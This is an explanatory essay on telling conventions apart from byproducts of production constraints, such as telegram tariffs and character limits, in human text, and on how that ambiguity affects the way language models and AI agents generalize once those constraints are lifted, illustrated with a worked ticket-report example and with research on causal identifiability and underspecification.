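# Convention or byproduct: when the cause of a pattern in human text matters for how AI models generalize

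## Conventions, byproducts and production constraints

Some patterns in human writing are conventions, which exist because writers follow one another. Others are byproducts of the conditions people wrote under, such as how much words cost, how much room there was, and how tired the writer was. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn both kinds from huge collections of human text. The cause of a pattern makes little difference as long as a model works under much the same conditions as those people did. It matters more when the conditions change, for example when software that does not get tired takes over work that tired people used to do.

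The message "Arrive Tuesday noon. Send car." has no articles, no prepositions and no "I". One possible cause is money. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so a customer who left out "I will" and "on" paid less. Another possible cause is house style. Everyone at a firm might write internal notes this way because that is how the firm's notes look, and a newcomer who wrote full sentences would seem not to know the place. Either cause could produce the same message, word for word. But if both writers switched to email, where extra words are free, the telegraph customer would no longer have a reason to drop words, while the clerk at the firm would still have his.

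Under the New Zealand Gazette's *Telegram Counting Rules*, full stops and commas were free, but other punctuation signs counted as a word each. Ross's booklet *How to Write Telegrams Properly* (1928) advised customers on wording, with sections called "How to Save Words" and "Eliminating Small Words". According to Boing Boing's *Elements of telegraphic style, 1928* (2016), an article about the booklet, telegraph companies counted "20th" as three words and "twentieth" as one. The New Zealand rules counted "1st" as a single word. A careful customer would have spelled out ordinals under the tariff Boing Boing describes but had less reason to under the New Zealand rules, and someone who later read only the telegrams might have taken the difference for a matter of taste.

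### What makes a pattern a convention

Most philosophers start from the account of convention in David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, where people do well by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to either of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 if they do not. Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person can gain by switching alone.

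For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how a group deals with a recurring coordination problem. People conform to it, expect each other to conform, and prefer that everyone conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have preferred everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention by this definition, but eating and sleeping are not, even though everybody does them.

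This is a lot to ask of people, and later work has mostly kept the core and relaxed the other requirements. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the core as the idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups. The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked for much less. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she gives natural conventions just two characteristics: they are patterns that people reproduce, and they spread partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because they are intrinsically better at doing something. Matczak (2022) points out in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* that her definition does not mention people's preferences or require most of the group to comply. Her definition seems to fit writing better. Someone who opens a letter to the tax office with "Dear" is usually copying other letters, not reasoning about what the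 tax office expects her to expect.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, make Millikan's definition more precise. They model a person as completing patterns from memory and the current situation, much as a language model continues a text. They argue that behaviour among strangers is appropriate when it fits a norm, and that a norm exists when a society has a widespread convention of "sanctioning", which means approving of something or disapproving of its opposite. Unlike a convention without sanctioning, a norm can keep people from doing something they would rather do.

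In this theory a pattern is a convention if people reproduce it and the reason they reproduce it is the weight of precedent. "Reproduce" means that the copy would have come out differently if the source had been different. Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test on memory. Take a person who greets people with "hello", and imagine editing all of her memories so that everyone in them says "duck duck duck" instead. Write *m* for her real memory, *m′* for the edited one, *a* for the old greeting and *a′* for the new one. Leaving out some of the notation, she is sensitive to convention if

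p(*a* | *m′*) < p(*a* | *m*)  and  p(*a* | *m′*) < p(*a′* | *m′*).

In words, the edit makes the old greeting less likely than it was before, and also less likely than the new one.

The definition excludes two kinds of pattern. A behavior is not a convention if people keep doing it because it works better than the alternatives, even if they learned it from each other. Nor is it a convention if they keep doing it because they do not know any other way. The first exclusion applies to telegram customers who learned from Ross to cut small words. They were, in a sense, copying, but the advice was worth taking because it saved money. Leibo and colleagues note that skills often spread by social learning without becoming conventional.

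The second exclusion is harder to reconcile with the older literature. Tyler Burge, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought their language was still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one, with similar effort, that would have served them about as well. That seems right for writing too, because many people have only seen letters laid out the way they learned at school. The two positions are compatible if ignorance of alternatives disqualifies a pattern only when that ignorance is the reason people keep it, since a person who knows of no alternative can still be following precedent.

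A convention, then, is a pattern that people reproduce because others follow and expect it, where another pattern could have done the same job. They don't have to know what the other pattern is. It also makes sense to treat conventionality as a matter of degree, since Millikan says only that precedent is "partly" responsible, and the philosopher Cailin O'Connor has argued that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

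### Byproducts and the limits behind them

A production constraint is a limit on how people produce text or act, such as a character limit, a price, a deadline, fatigue or a lack of means. A byproduct is a pattern in text that results from the conditions under which the text was produced and that nobody follows as a norm.

Early mobile phones show how a production constraint can leave a byproduct in text. Typing one letter could take several presses of a key, and a message generally had to stay within 160 characters, so people shortened words. In a timed exam, the constraint is time, and the byproduct is a last paragraph much thinner than the first. For someone typing late at night, the constraint is fatigue, and the byproduct is more errors towards the end of the document. Conventions, by contrast, include opening a letter with "Dear", putting the day before the month in a British date (Americans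 do the reverse), and using double quotation marks where another publisher uses single ones. These save nobody any real effort, and each could be replaced by its alternative if everybody switched at once.

A byproduct can be deliberate. Telegraph customers cut words on purpose, but their style was still a byproduct because their reason for it was the tariff, which would have applied even if every other customer had written in full sentences. A byproduct should therefore persist if other people start writing differently, but disappear if the production constraint is lifted. A convention should change with what other people write and remain when the constraint is gone. Real cases are messier, partly because a habit that begins as a byproduct can outlive its constraint and become a convention.

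Some patterns are neither conventions nor byproducts. Recipes list the ingredients before the steps, probably mainly because cooks want to know what to buy. People keep this order because it works, so it is not a convention as Leibo and colleagues define the term. It is not a byproduct either, because no limit on the writer produced it.

### What a language model learns from

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a very large amount of text, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then looks up which token really did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have had a higher probability. It repeats this across the whole collection. The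 quantity it tries to make small is

loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it).

Suppose the clipped message from earlier is in the collection. After "Arrive", the model might put a probability of 40% on "on" and 5% on "Tuesday". The next token is "Tuesday", so the loss for this token is −ln 0.05, or about 3, and the procedure makes "Tuesday" more likely in contexts like this one. The calculation doesn't include the price of a word or the habits of a firm, so if the preceding text is the same, the adjustment is the same whether the writer was a telegraph customer saving money or a clerk following house style.

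So a model can learn about the writer's situation, such as the bill, the keypad, the deadline or the time of night, only if it left some trace in the text. A telegram may carry the telegraph company's heading, and Ross's booklet could itself be included in a training collection. People disagree about how far such traces help settle the cause of a pattern. But someone who has paid by the word to send a telegram has a kind of evidence that its text does not include.

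After pretraining, developers shape the model for actual use in a stage called post-training. They typically train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems had come from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning. That is still a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of building these systems.

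Post-training adds information about what somebody wants the model to do. If the people who score the answers prefer full sentences, the model will tend to write full sentences, even if the telegrams in its training data were clipped. This can change the model's behaviour without giving it any information about the telegraph tariff that led the original writers to clip their sentences, because the scores depend only on the answers and the scorers.

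### Zipf's law, where scholars face a similar problem

People who study language have run into the same sort of difficulty, even with much more information than a model has in pretraining. Their best-known case is Zipf's law. When the words in a large body of text are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is roughly proportional to *r*^−α, with α usually close to 1. If α is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often.

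Many researchers have explained this by efficient communication, arguing that languages settle into a distribution of words that serves people well for the effort they put in. In 1957, George Miller put forward an explanation that doesn't require communication. If a monkey hits the keys of a typewriter at random, including the space bar, the "words" between the spaces follow a similar curve.

Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, works the second explanation out in full. The model has an alphabet of *m* equally likely letters and a space that comes up with probability *q*, and each character is independent of the ones before it. A word continues until the next space, so every extra letter multiplies the probability of reaching that length by 1 − *q*. It also multiplies the number of possible words by *m*. Any particular word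 of length *k* therefore has a probability proportional to ((1 − *q*)/*m*)^*k*. Now rank the words by probability. All the one-letter words come first, then all the two-letter words, and so on, which puts a word of length *k* at a rank of the order of *m*^*k*. Length thus grows with the logarithm of rank, and substituting this into the probability gives

p(*r*) ∝ *r*^−α,  with  α = 1 − ln(1 − *q*)/ln *m*.

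With 26 letters and a space as one character in five, the exponent α is about 1.07, close to what researchers find in real languages. The preprint is inconsistent about one detail of the word-length formula, but α does not depend on it.

Berman also derives a "critical length", at which words go from turning up repeatedly to turning up once at most. For a text of *N* characters it is

*k** ≈ ln(*Nq*²)/(ln *m* − ln(1 − *q*)).

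With the same alphabet and a million characters, this works out to about three letters. Here the random model clearly does not match real language, since a million characters of ordinary English will contain "because" many times. Berman acknowledges such failures. The model treats all words of the same length as equally likely, produces long runs of a single letter, and has no grammar or subject matter. It also predicts an exact relationship between a word's length and its frequency that real texts do not show.

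The derivation shows that random cutting is enough to produce a curve like Zipf's, but not that the curve in English came about that way. Random text is usually treated as a baseline to compare real language with, and Berman mostly shares this view, but in one place calls Zipf-like distributions "necessary consequences" of very simple assumptions about symbols. The distributions do follow from those assumptions, but the assumptions are false of human language. The efficiency explanation could still be true, but the curve is not evidence for it, since the curve would look much the same without any efficiency.

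The comparison with conventions and byproducts is only an analogy. Efficient communication is not a convention, since efficient patterns persist because they work well. But in both cases, a pattern has two possible causes and the text is consistent with either. Counting the words in another thousand books would give a smoother curve but would not resolve the disagreement. Progress requires a different kind of observation, such as the relationship between word length and frequency, where the two explanations make different predictions.

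## How two explanations can fit the same text and disagree in a new setting

Two small causal models are enough to show how a convention and a byproduct can produce the same text. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that works out its value from the values of its causes. Call the text *T*. In the convention model, *T* depends on a norm *N*, meaning whatever the writers in a group follow and expect of each other. In the byproduct model, *T* depends on a production constraint *K*, such as a character limit. Both models also need a term for everything else that affects what people write, such as the events of the day:

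convention:  *T* ← *f*(*N*, *U*)

byproduct:  *T* ← *g*(*K*, *V*)

If *K* had the same value, *k*₀, every time somebody wrote one of the training texts, then *f* and *g* can give exactly the same probability to every text. The difference appears only when someone changes *K* to *k*₁. The convention rule does not include *K*, so under that rule people go on writing as before. In the byproduct model, *T* now comes from *g*(*k*₁, *V*). None of the training texts came from that part of *g*, so the two models can disagree about *T* by any amount.

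People often leave constant conditions out of their causal models, usually without harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if somebody presses the igniter and by 0 if nobody does. The flame also needs oxygen, but oxygen is not in the equation because there is always enough of it. The equation works outdoors but would fail in a sealed room. A character limit that never changes is a constant condition like the oxygen, except that it may have had no effect on the text.

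### A ticket system with a character limit

Imagine a company where engineers file a short report each time they fix a computer problem. The ticket system cuts reports off at 300 characters, and 95% of the reports omit side effects. An engineer might write that she restarted the mail server, but not that this logged everybody out. The company then trains an AI agent on the old reports and lets it do some of the repairs. The agent also writes reports, but with no length limit. Should it list side effects?

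The engineers may have had a convention that reports cover the fault and the fix, while side effects go in the team's chat. Another team could have put everything in the report and managed just as well. Or the 300-character limit may have left no room for side effects, making the omission a byproduct. For the example to work, both explanations have to fit everything in the old reports, including their length. The limit would be a poor explanation if most reports had stopped at 120 characters, so in this example most of them ran close to 300. The convention also fits that length if the engineers liked to fill the space with details of the fix.

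Assume also that without the limit, 5% of the engineers' reports would list side effects under the convention explanation, the same as before, and 80% would under the byproduct explanation. A reader who knows all this starts by thinking each explanation is 50% likely. To update by Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she has just seen under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

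An old report that omits side effects has a probability of 95% under both explanations, so the ratio is 1. An old report that lists them has a probability of 5% under both, and the ratio is again 1. She could read ten million old reports and still be at 50%. A single report from an engineer who had no limit is different. If it lists side effects, the probability of the byproduct explanation becomes

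0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94%,

and if it omits them, the probability of the convention explanation becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

| What the reader sees | Probability under convention | Probability under byproduct | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old report, omits side effects | 95% | 95% | 50% for each |
| Old report, lists them | 5% | 5% | 50% for each |
| Unrestricted report, lists them | 5% | 80% | 94% byproduct |
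| Unrestricted report, omits them | 95% | 20% | 83% convention |

The unrestricted report has to come from one of the engineers. A report by the agent isn't useful evidence, because its contents depend on what the agent learned from the old reports, not on why the engineers wrote them that way. This could cause trouble if the company trains its next agent on the first agent's reports, because the new training data will contain thousands of unrestricted reports that all repeat the first agent's guess.

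A trained model may write a long report that mentions no side effects, without doing any of this arithmetic or holding anything like a 50% belief. Its attribution, meaning the explanation that fits its behaviour once the constraint changes, is then convention, even if the engineers' real reason was the limit.

### Why more of the same text does not help

Suppose someone has to guess, from the old reports alone, what share of the engineers' reports would list side effects if there were no limit. The true share is either 5% or 80%, depending on which explanation is right. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 42.5%, which is off by 37.5 percentage points either way. Another year of old reports would not reduce that error.

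Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general result of this kind for causal models with yes-or-no variables. Models that fit the observations perfectly can still disagree about what would happen if someone stepped in and set some of the variables. If the two that disagree most do so in a share *d* of these cases, then whatever method a learner uses, it will be wrong in at least *d*/2 of the cases on average under at least one of the two models. Where the two models give different answers, no single answer is right under both, so the learner's error rates under the two models must add up to at least *d*, and one of them must be at least half of *d*. More observations help only if they include new situations, and some situations never come up however long one watches.

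The paper also tests image classifiers. In its training images of handwritten digits, ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or colour. After 60,000 examples, ordinary networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the labels based on shape 26% of the time, as often as labels based on colour do.

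The same thing can happen with language models. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models use, on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, and the loss doesn't depend on how the model would continue it. When given prompts like this, the model still made the numbers match 43.7% of the time. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra training signal, helpful in one case and harmful in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test data but scored very differently on the prompts that broke the second rule.

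Strings of *a*s and *b*s don't involve norms or character limits, so the experiment supports the argument only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because the models learned by predicting the next token, as language models do in pretraining. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one of several explanations that fit its data equally well.

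Real training data are rarely as clean as this. The old reports may include a few that engineers emailed when the ticket system was down. In principle these would separate the two explanations, but training may make little use of them. Suppose that one report in 10,000 is unrestricted, that 80% of such reports list side effects, and that a model predicts only 5% of them will. Correcting this error would lower the model's average loss by only about 0.0002 per report. Reizinger and colleagues prove something similar about the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. Two models can be arbitrarily close in how well they fit the training distribution even though only one has this ability.

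Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training process that could return many different models, all equally good on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples uses the standard equations for an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can't determine β and *D* separately. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 1.2 per day and *D* = 1 day. But the equations imply that about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic,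 against about 1.5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in real data too. They built 1,000 formulas for predicting people's eye pressure from their genes, which differed only in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds. A formula's accuracy in the first group was only weakly related to its accuracy in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

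*Predicting is not Understanding (2022)* states that the training objective by definition does not determine how a model performs out of distribution, meaning on data unlike the training data in the relevant respects, because the objective measures errors only on data from the original source. As an epidemic goes on, the number of people who can still catch the disease falls by itself and the case counts begin to separate the two values of β, but the ticket system's 300-character limit stays in place until somebody changes it. Forecasters who cannot wait use outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. The company could likewise ask an engineer why she left side effects out, and it might learn more from her answer than from the whole archive of reports.

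### Observation and intervention

Even if the constraint had varied in the old data, that might not have been enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the ticket system had always let senior engineers write as much as they liked, and 80% of their reports listed side effects. This fits the byproduct explanation, but senior engineers may also list more side effects because they get the worst failures, which have the most side effects, or because they have a convention of their own. So the reports of people who happen to have no limit may not show what the company's engineers would write if someone removed the limit and changed nothing else, which is what the company wants to know.

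Removing the limit in this way is an intervention, which means we set a variable ourselves, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leave all the other rules the same. In the usual notation, P(*T* | *K* = *k*₁) is the probability of a text *T* when we observe that *K* is *k*₁, and P(*T* | do(*K* = *k*₁)) is its probability when we set *K* to *k*₁.

The survival rate among patients who take a drug can be very different from the rate if everyone took it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and only they have high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe a certain drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. It appears to work well, because 74% of the patients who took it survived,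 compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

Bareinboim and colleagues also show that for any causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for everything one could observe but different probabilities for some interventions. In their simplest example, half of the patients get a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. In one model the treatment does nothing, so half would recover if everyone got it, while in the other three quarters would. The second model's rule for recovery has an extra clause that applies only to a combination of circumstances that never occurs unless somebody intervenes. The part of *g* that deals with *k*₁ is like that clause. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal claims generally need some assumption that does not come from the observations.

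So text can fail to separate the explanations either because the constraint never varied or because it varied only together with other things. The company could solve both problems by switching off the limit for a random half of its engineers, so that who had the limit didn't depend on seniority.

Khanzadeh and colleagues describe how to choose such tests efficiently. Their procedure lists the models that still fit, finds an intervention on which they disagree, carries it out, and removes the models that predicted the result incorrectly. It stops when the remaining models agree about every intervention that requires no more than a chosen amount of effort. Several models may remain, but there is no need to know which is true to predict the results of those interventions. For the digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

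The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested cases where it was not, using networks that bypassed a component all the listed models relied on. The procedure could then certify a wrong answer without any sign of an error. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. The ticket example lists only two models, and it's easy to think of others.

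### Habits that stay and conventions that lapse

Real people could depart in both directions from the simple prediction that a byproduct ends with its constraint and a convention outlasts it.

An engineer who has kept her reports to 300 characters for ten years may not start writing longer ones immediately when the limit is removed. She writes short reports out of habit, not because her colleagues write them or expect them from her. Suppose that, because of habits like hers, only 20% of reports list side effects in the first month under the byproduct explanation, and that the figure reaches 80% later. Then a first-month report that omits side effects is weak evidence for the convention explanation, raising its probability from 50% to 54%, compared with 83% under the original numbers. A first-month report that lists them is stronger evidence for the byproduct explanation, raising its probability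 from 50% to 80%.

Conventions can lapse, too. Perhaps the team put side effects in the chat because reports were too short for them. Once reports have room, somebody tries listing side effects there, others find it handy, and after half a year 50% of reports list them, even though the old practice was a true convention. A report from that period that lists side effects raises the probability of the byproduct explanation to only about 62%. Old habits can therefore distort an early test, and new conventions can distort a late one. Tracking how the share of reports that list side effects changes over the months may be more useful.

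In this second case the limit was one of the causes of the norm, so the causal chain runs from *K* to *N* to *T*. Both explanations are then partly right, because engineers omit side effects as their colleagues do, and the practice began because of the limit. Just after the limit is removed, what engineers write depends mainly on the norm, but a year later it may depend on whether the norm still serves a purpose. A byproduct can also turn into a convention if new engineers learn to write reports by reading old ones. A newcomer who has only the archive to learn from is in much the same position as the agent, and if she copies the old reports, the next newcomer will have one more example to follow.

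Changing the norm instead of the limit would help here. The company could keep the 300-character limit, ask half of a team to start listing side effects, and watch what the other half does. If the omission is a convention, the other half should start listing them too. If they leave side effects out for lack of space or out of habit, they should carry on as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if no hidden cause affects several of the variables, working out the causal structure by intervening on one variable at a time may require intervening on all but one of them. With *N*, *K* and *T*, that means two experiments.

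### Acting without knowing the cause

The agent has to write its reports even if no one runs these experiments. To decide whether to include side effects, it needs some idea of what readers want, which is a separate question from why the engineers left them out. The simplest assumption is that readers look for side effects in the chat and don't want them in the report if the omission was a convention, but would have liked to see them in the report all along if it was a byproduct.

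The two possible mistakes are unlikely to be equally bad. A reader who never learns that a repair logged everybody out may lose a morning over it, while an unwanted paragraph takes a few seconds to skip. Say that omitting something readers wanted costs 10, and including something they did not want costs 1. Let *c* be the probability of the convention explanation. Then the expected costs are

including side effects:  1 × *c*

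omitting side effects:  10 × (1 − *c*)

Including them is better if *c* is less than 10/11, or about 91%. At 50%, the expected loss is 0.5 from including them and 5 from omitting them, so the decision is clear even though the cause is completely unknown.

The better policy remains the same after one unrestricted report, whatever that report contains. If the engineer lists side effects, *c* falls to 6%. If she omits them, *c* rises to 83%, still below the 91% needed to change the policy. A reader who wants to understand the engineers learns a lot from that report, but the agent should ignore it when choosing a policy. If two such reports from different engineers both omit side effects, *c* rises to about 96%, and it becomes better to leave them out. On these numbers, waiting for two reports before choosing a policy would save about 0.25 per ticket on average.

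The assumption about readers is the weak point, because some conventions suit writers better than readers. The engineers might have had an understanding that nobody mentions outages they caused, a convention that would help nobody else. The company would then want its agent to list side effects whether the omission was a convention or a byproduct, so the cause would no longer affect what the agent should do.

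### When the ambiguity matters

Each of the ways in which the problem can go away gives a condition for it to matter. There are five.

1. The production constraint changes. As long as the agent has to use the same 300-character box as the engineers, the two explanations predict the same reports. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning (2019)* makes a similar point about programs that learn to act by copying experts. Such a program may mistake something that merely goes along with an expert's action for its cause. This does no harm while conditions stay as they were in training, but it can be catastrophic when they change.

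2. The best act under one explanation differs from the best act under the other. This fails if readers need the side effects either way, as with the engineers who kept quiet about their own outages. It also fails for any repair that has no side effects to report.

3. The training data lacked useful variation in the constraint. Either it never varied, or it varied only together with other things, like the seniority of the engineers. A good deal of real text does come from before and after a change of this kind, as when Twitter raised its character limit.

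4. Nothing later settled the matter. The company could simply tell the agent to list side effects, or reward it for doing so in post-training. This would settle what the agent does without anyone finding out why the engineers did otherwise. It may not settle what the agent does about some other pattern in the reports that nobody thought to mention.

5. No act is acceptable under both explanations. The best act can depend on the explanation while another act is good enough under either. With the costs above, listing side effects never costs more than 1, and if the company can live with that, it has no need to find out about the convention.

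The ticket example is not a serious problem by the last of these as it stands, but it becomes one if both mistakes are very harmful. Suppose that another program reads the reports and fails on unexpected text, so that including unwanted side effects also carries a loss of 10. The threshold then falls from 91% to 50%, which is the probability the agent started with, so the agent has no reason to prefer either act. It might still avoid both mistakes, for example by putting the side effects in a separate file or asking someone before it files the first report.

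## The view that the learner's own biases decide

In the ticket example, no number of old reports could change a reader's starting belief about the cause. A neural network has no explicit starting belief, but it has an inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, its initial weights, the training procedure and anything it learned earlier. On one view, this bias decides what a model does when the production constraint is gone, because the cause of a pattern is non-identifiable from text, meaning that no amount of text determines it.

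### Preferences and limitations

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value have a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from how they act. This would be fairly easy if people always chose what was best by their own standards. But people forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, so the program has to infer both what they want and what gets in their way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program cannot separate the two using behaviour alone.

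They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy comes from a reward function *R*, which scores each possible action by how much the person wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if

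*p*(*R*) = π.

Take an engineer who leaves side effects out of her reports late at night. She may prefer short reports at that hour and write exactly what she prefers. Or she may want complete reports but have a planner that drops the last items when she is tired. Both pairs produce the same policy. (Tiredness fits this framework better than the 300-character limit, which belongs to the engineer's surroundings and not to her planning.)

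Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. So the engineer's behaviour is compatible with wanting complete reports, wanting short ones, or wanting the mail server to fail.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Such an observer could predict what the engineer would write after a good night's sleep, which the company cannot do from its archive, but still would not know what she wants. That matters if the company's agent, which never gets tired, is supposed to do what she wants rather than what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible loss is large. Whatever the agent does, there is a reward function compatible with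 the policy under which the agent falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs π regardless. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Given a program for π, either explanation takes only a few extra lines of code. No planner and reward function that together produce π can be much simpler than π itself, because a very short program can recover π by applying the planner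 to the reward function.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

which means that −*p* and −*R* together fit the behaviour exactly as well as *p* and *R* do, and take a program of about the same length. Someone who wants complete reports and usually manages to write them is about as simple, by this measure, as someone who wants incomplete reports and usually fails.

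Part of the argument is less secure. Program length depends on the programming language, and anyone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that it has to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

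They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot get from observation. Concluding as much about conventions and byproducts would be a stretch.

 

Neither explanation of the old reports is absurd in the way that a planner with no goals is, and simplicity might help to choose between them. A shortage of space could explain why the reports omit side effects, articles and greetings, while the convention explanation would need a separate norm for each omission. But a preference for simple explanations is itself an inductive bias, and the simpler explanation may be wrong.

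### What a reader can recover from words alone

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove a limit on how well anyone could work out a speaker's meaning from text alone. In their model, a speaker in a context *C* intends a meaning *M* and produces an utterance *U*. The context is everything apart from the utterance, including who is talking, what they can see and what they said earlier. The listener shares this context and usually works out the meaning.

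They measure uncertainty by entropy, written *H*. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Their starting point is the equation

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance and knowing the context. The last term is how much the context reveals about the meaning beyond what the utterance reveals.

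Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, for example, and may ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" Suppose the words alone leave "you" and "she" equally likely as the missing pronoun. Then *H*(*M* | *U*) is one bit. A friend who has just had dinner with the speaker knows that the question is for her, so *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) is zero and the context supplies the whole bit. A text-only learner, which sees the text but not the circumstances it was written in, has to guess.

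Theorem 1 limits how often such a guess can be exactly right. Suppose there are *n* possible meanings, and a decoder guesses the meaning from some representation of the utterance, such as the activity inside a language model that has just read it. If *p* is the probability of a correct guess, then

*p* ≤ 1 − (*H*(*M* | *U*) − *H*₂(*p*)) / log(*n* − 1),

where *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. With 12 possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, *p* can be at most about 87%. This holds for any representation and any decoder, even after training on unlimited text, because processing an utterance cannot add information about the meaning that the utterance lacked.

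Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which drop the pronoun. They estimated a ceiling of about 93%. A crude rule that uses the pronoun when there is one and otherwise defaults to "I" scored 85%. Decoders that used the internal activity of six models did only slightly better. They all stayed below the ceiling, as they must if the theorem is valid and the estimate is good. Their small gain over the crude rule is more informative, although the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think it plausible that stronger models would get closer to the ceiling.

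Their result concerns what a speaker means by a single utterance. To extend it to the cause of a regularity, let *M* be the cause (convention or byproduct), *U* the whole archive of reports, and *C* the circumstances in which the engineers wrote them. The equation still holds, because it is true of any three random variables. The formula for the ceiling can't be used when there are only two possibilities, because log(2 − 1) is zero, but Fano's inequality, the standard result behind it, then becomes *H*₂(*p*) ≥ *H*(*M* | *U*). If the archive leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the cause, no reader can identify it more reliably than by flipping a coin.

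Cheng and Cotterell assume that *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) is small because people generally understand each other. This assumption is harder to extend to the cause of an omission. A person who knew everything about the engineers' circumstances might still not know why they left out side effects, and the engineers themselves might disagree. The theorem also leaves open how large *H*(*M* | *U*) is for a huge archive, in which some of the writers may complain about the character limit. If *H*(*M* | *U*) is close to zero, the text identifies the cause.

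### Models that agree in training and differ afterwards

When training data leave a question open, copies of the same model may end up with different answers. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretraining and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the part that gives the final answer.

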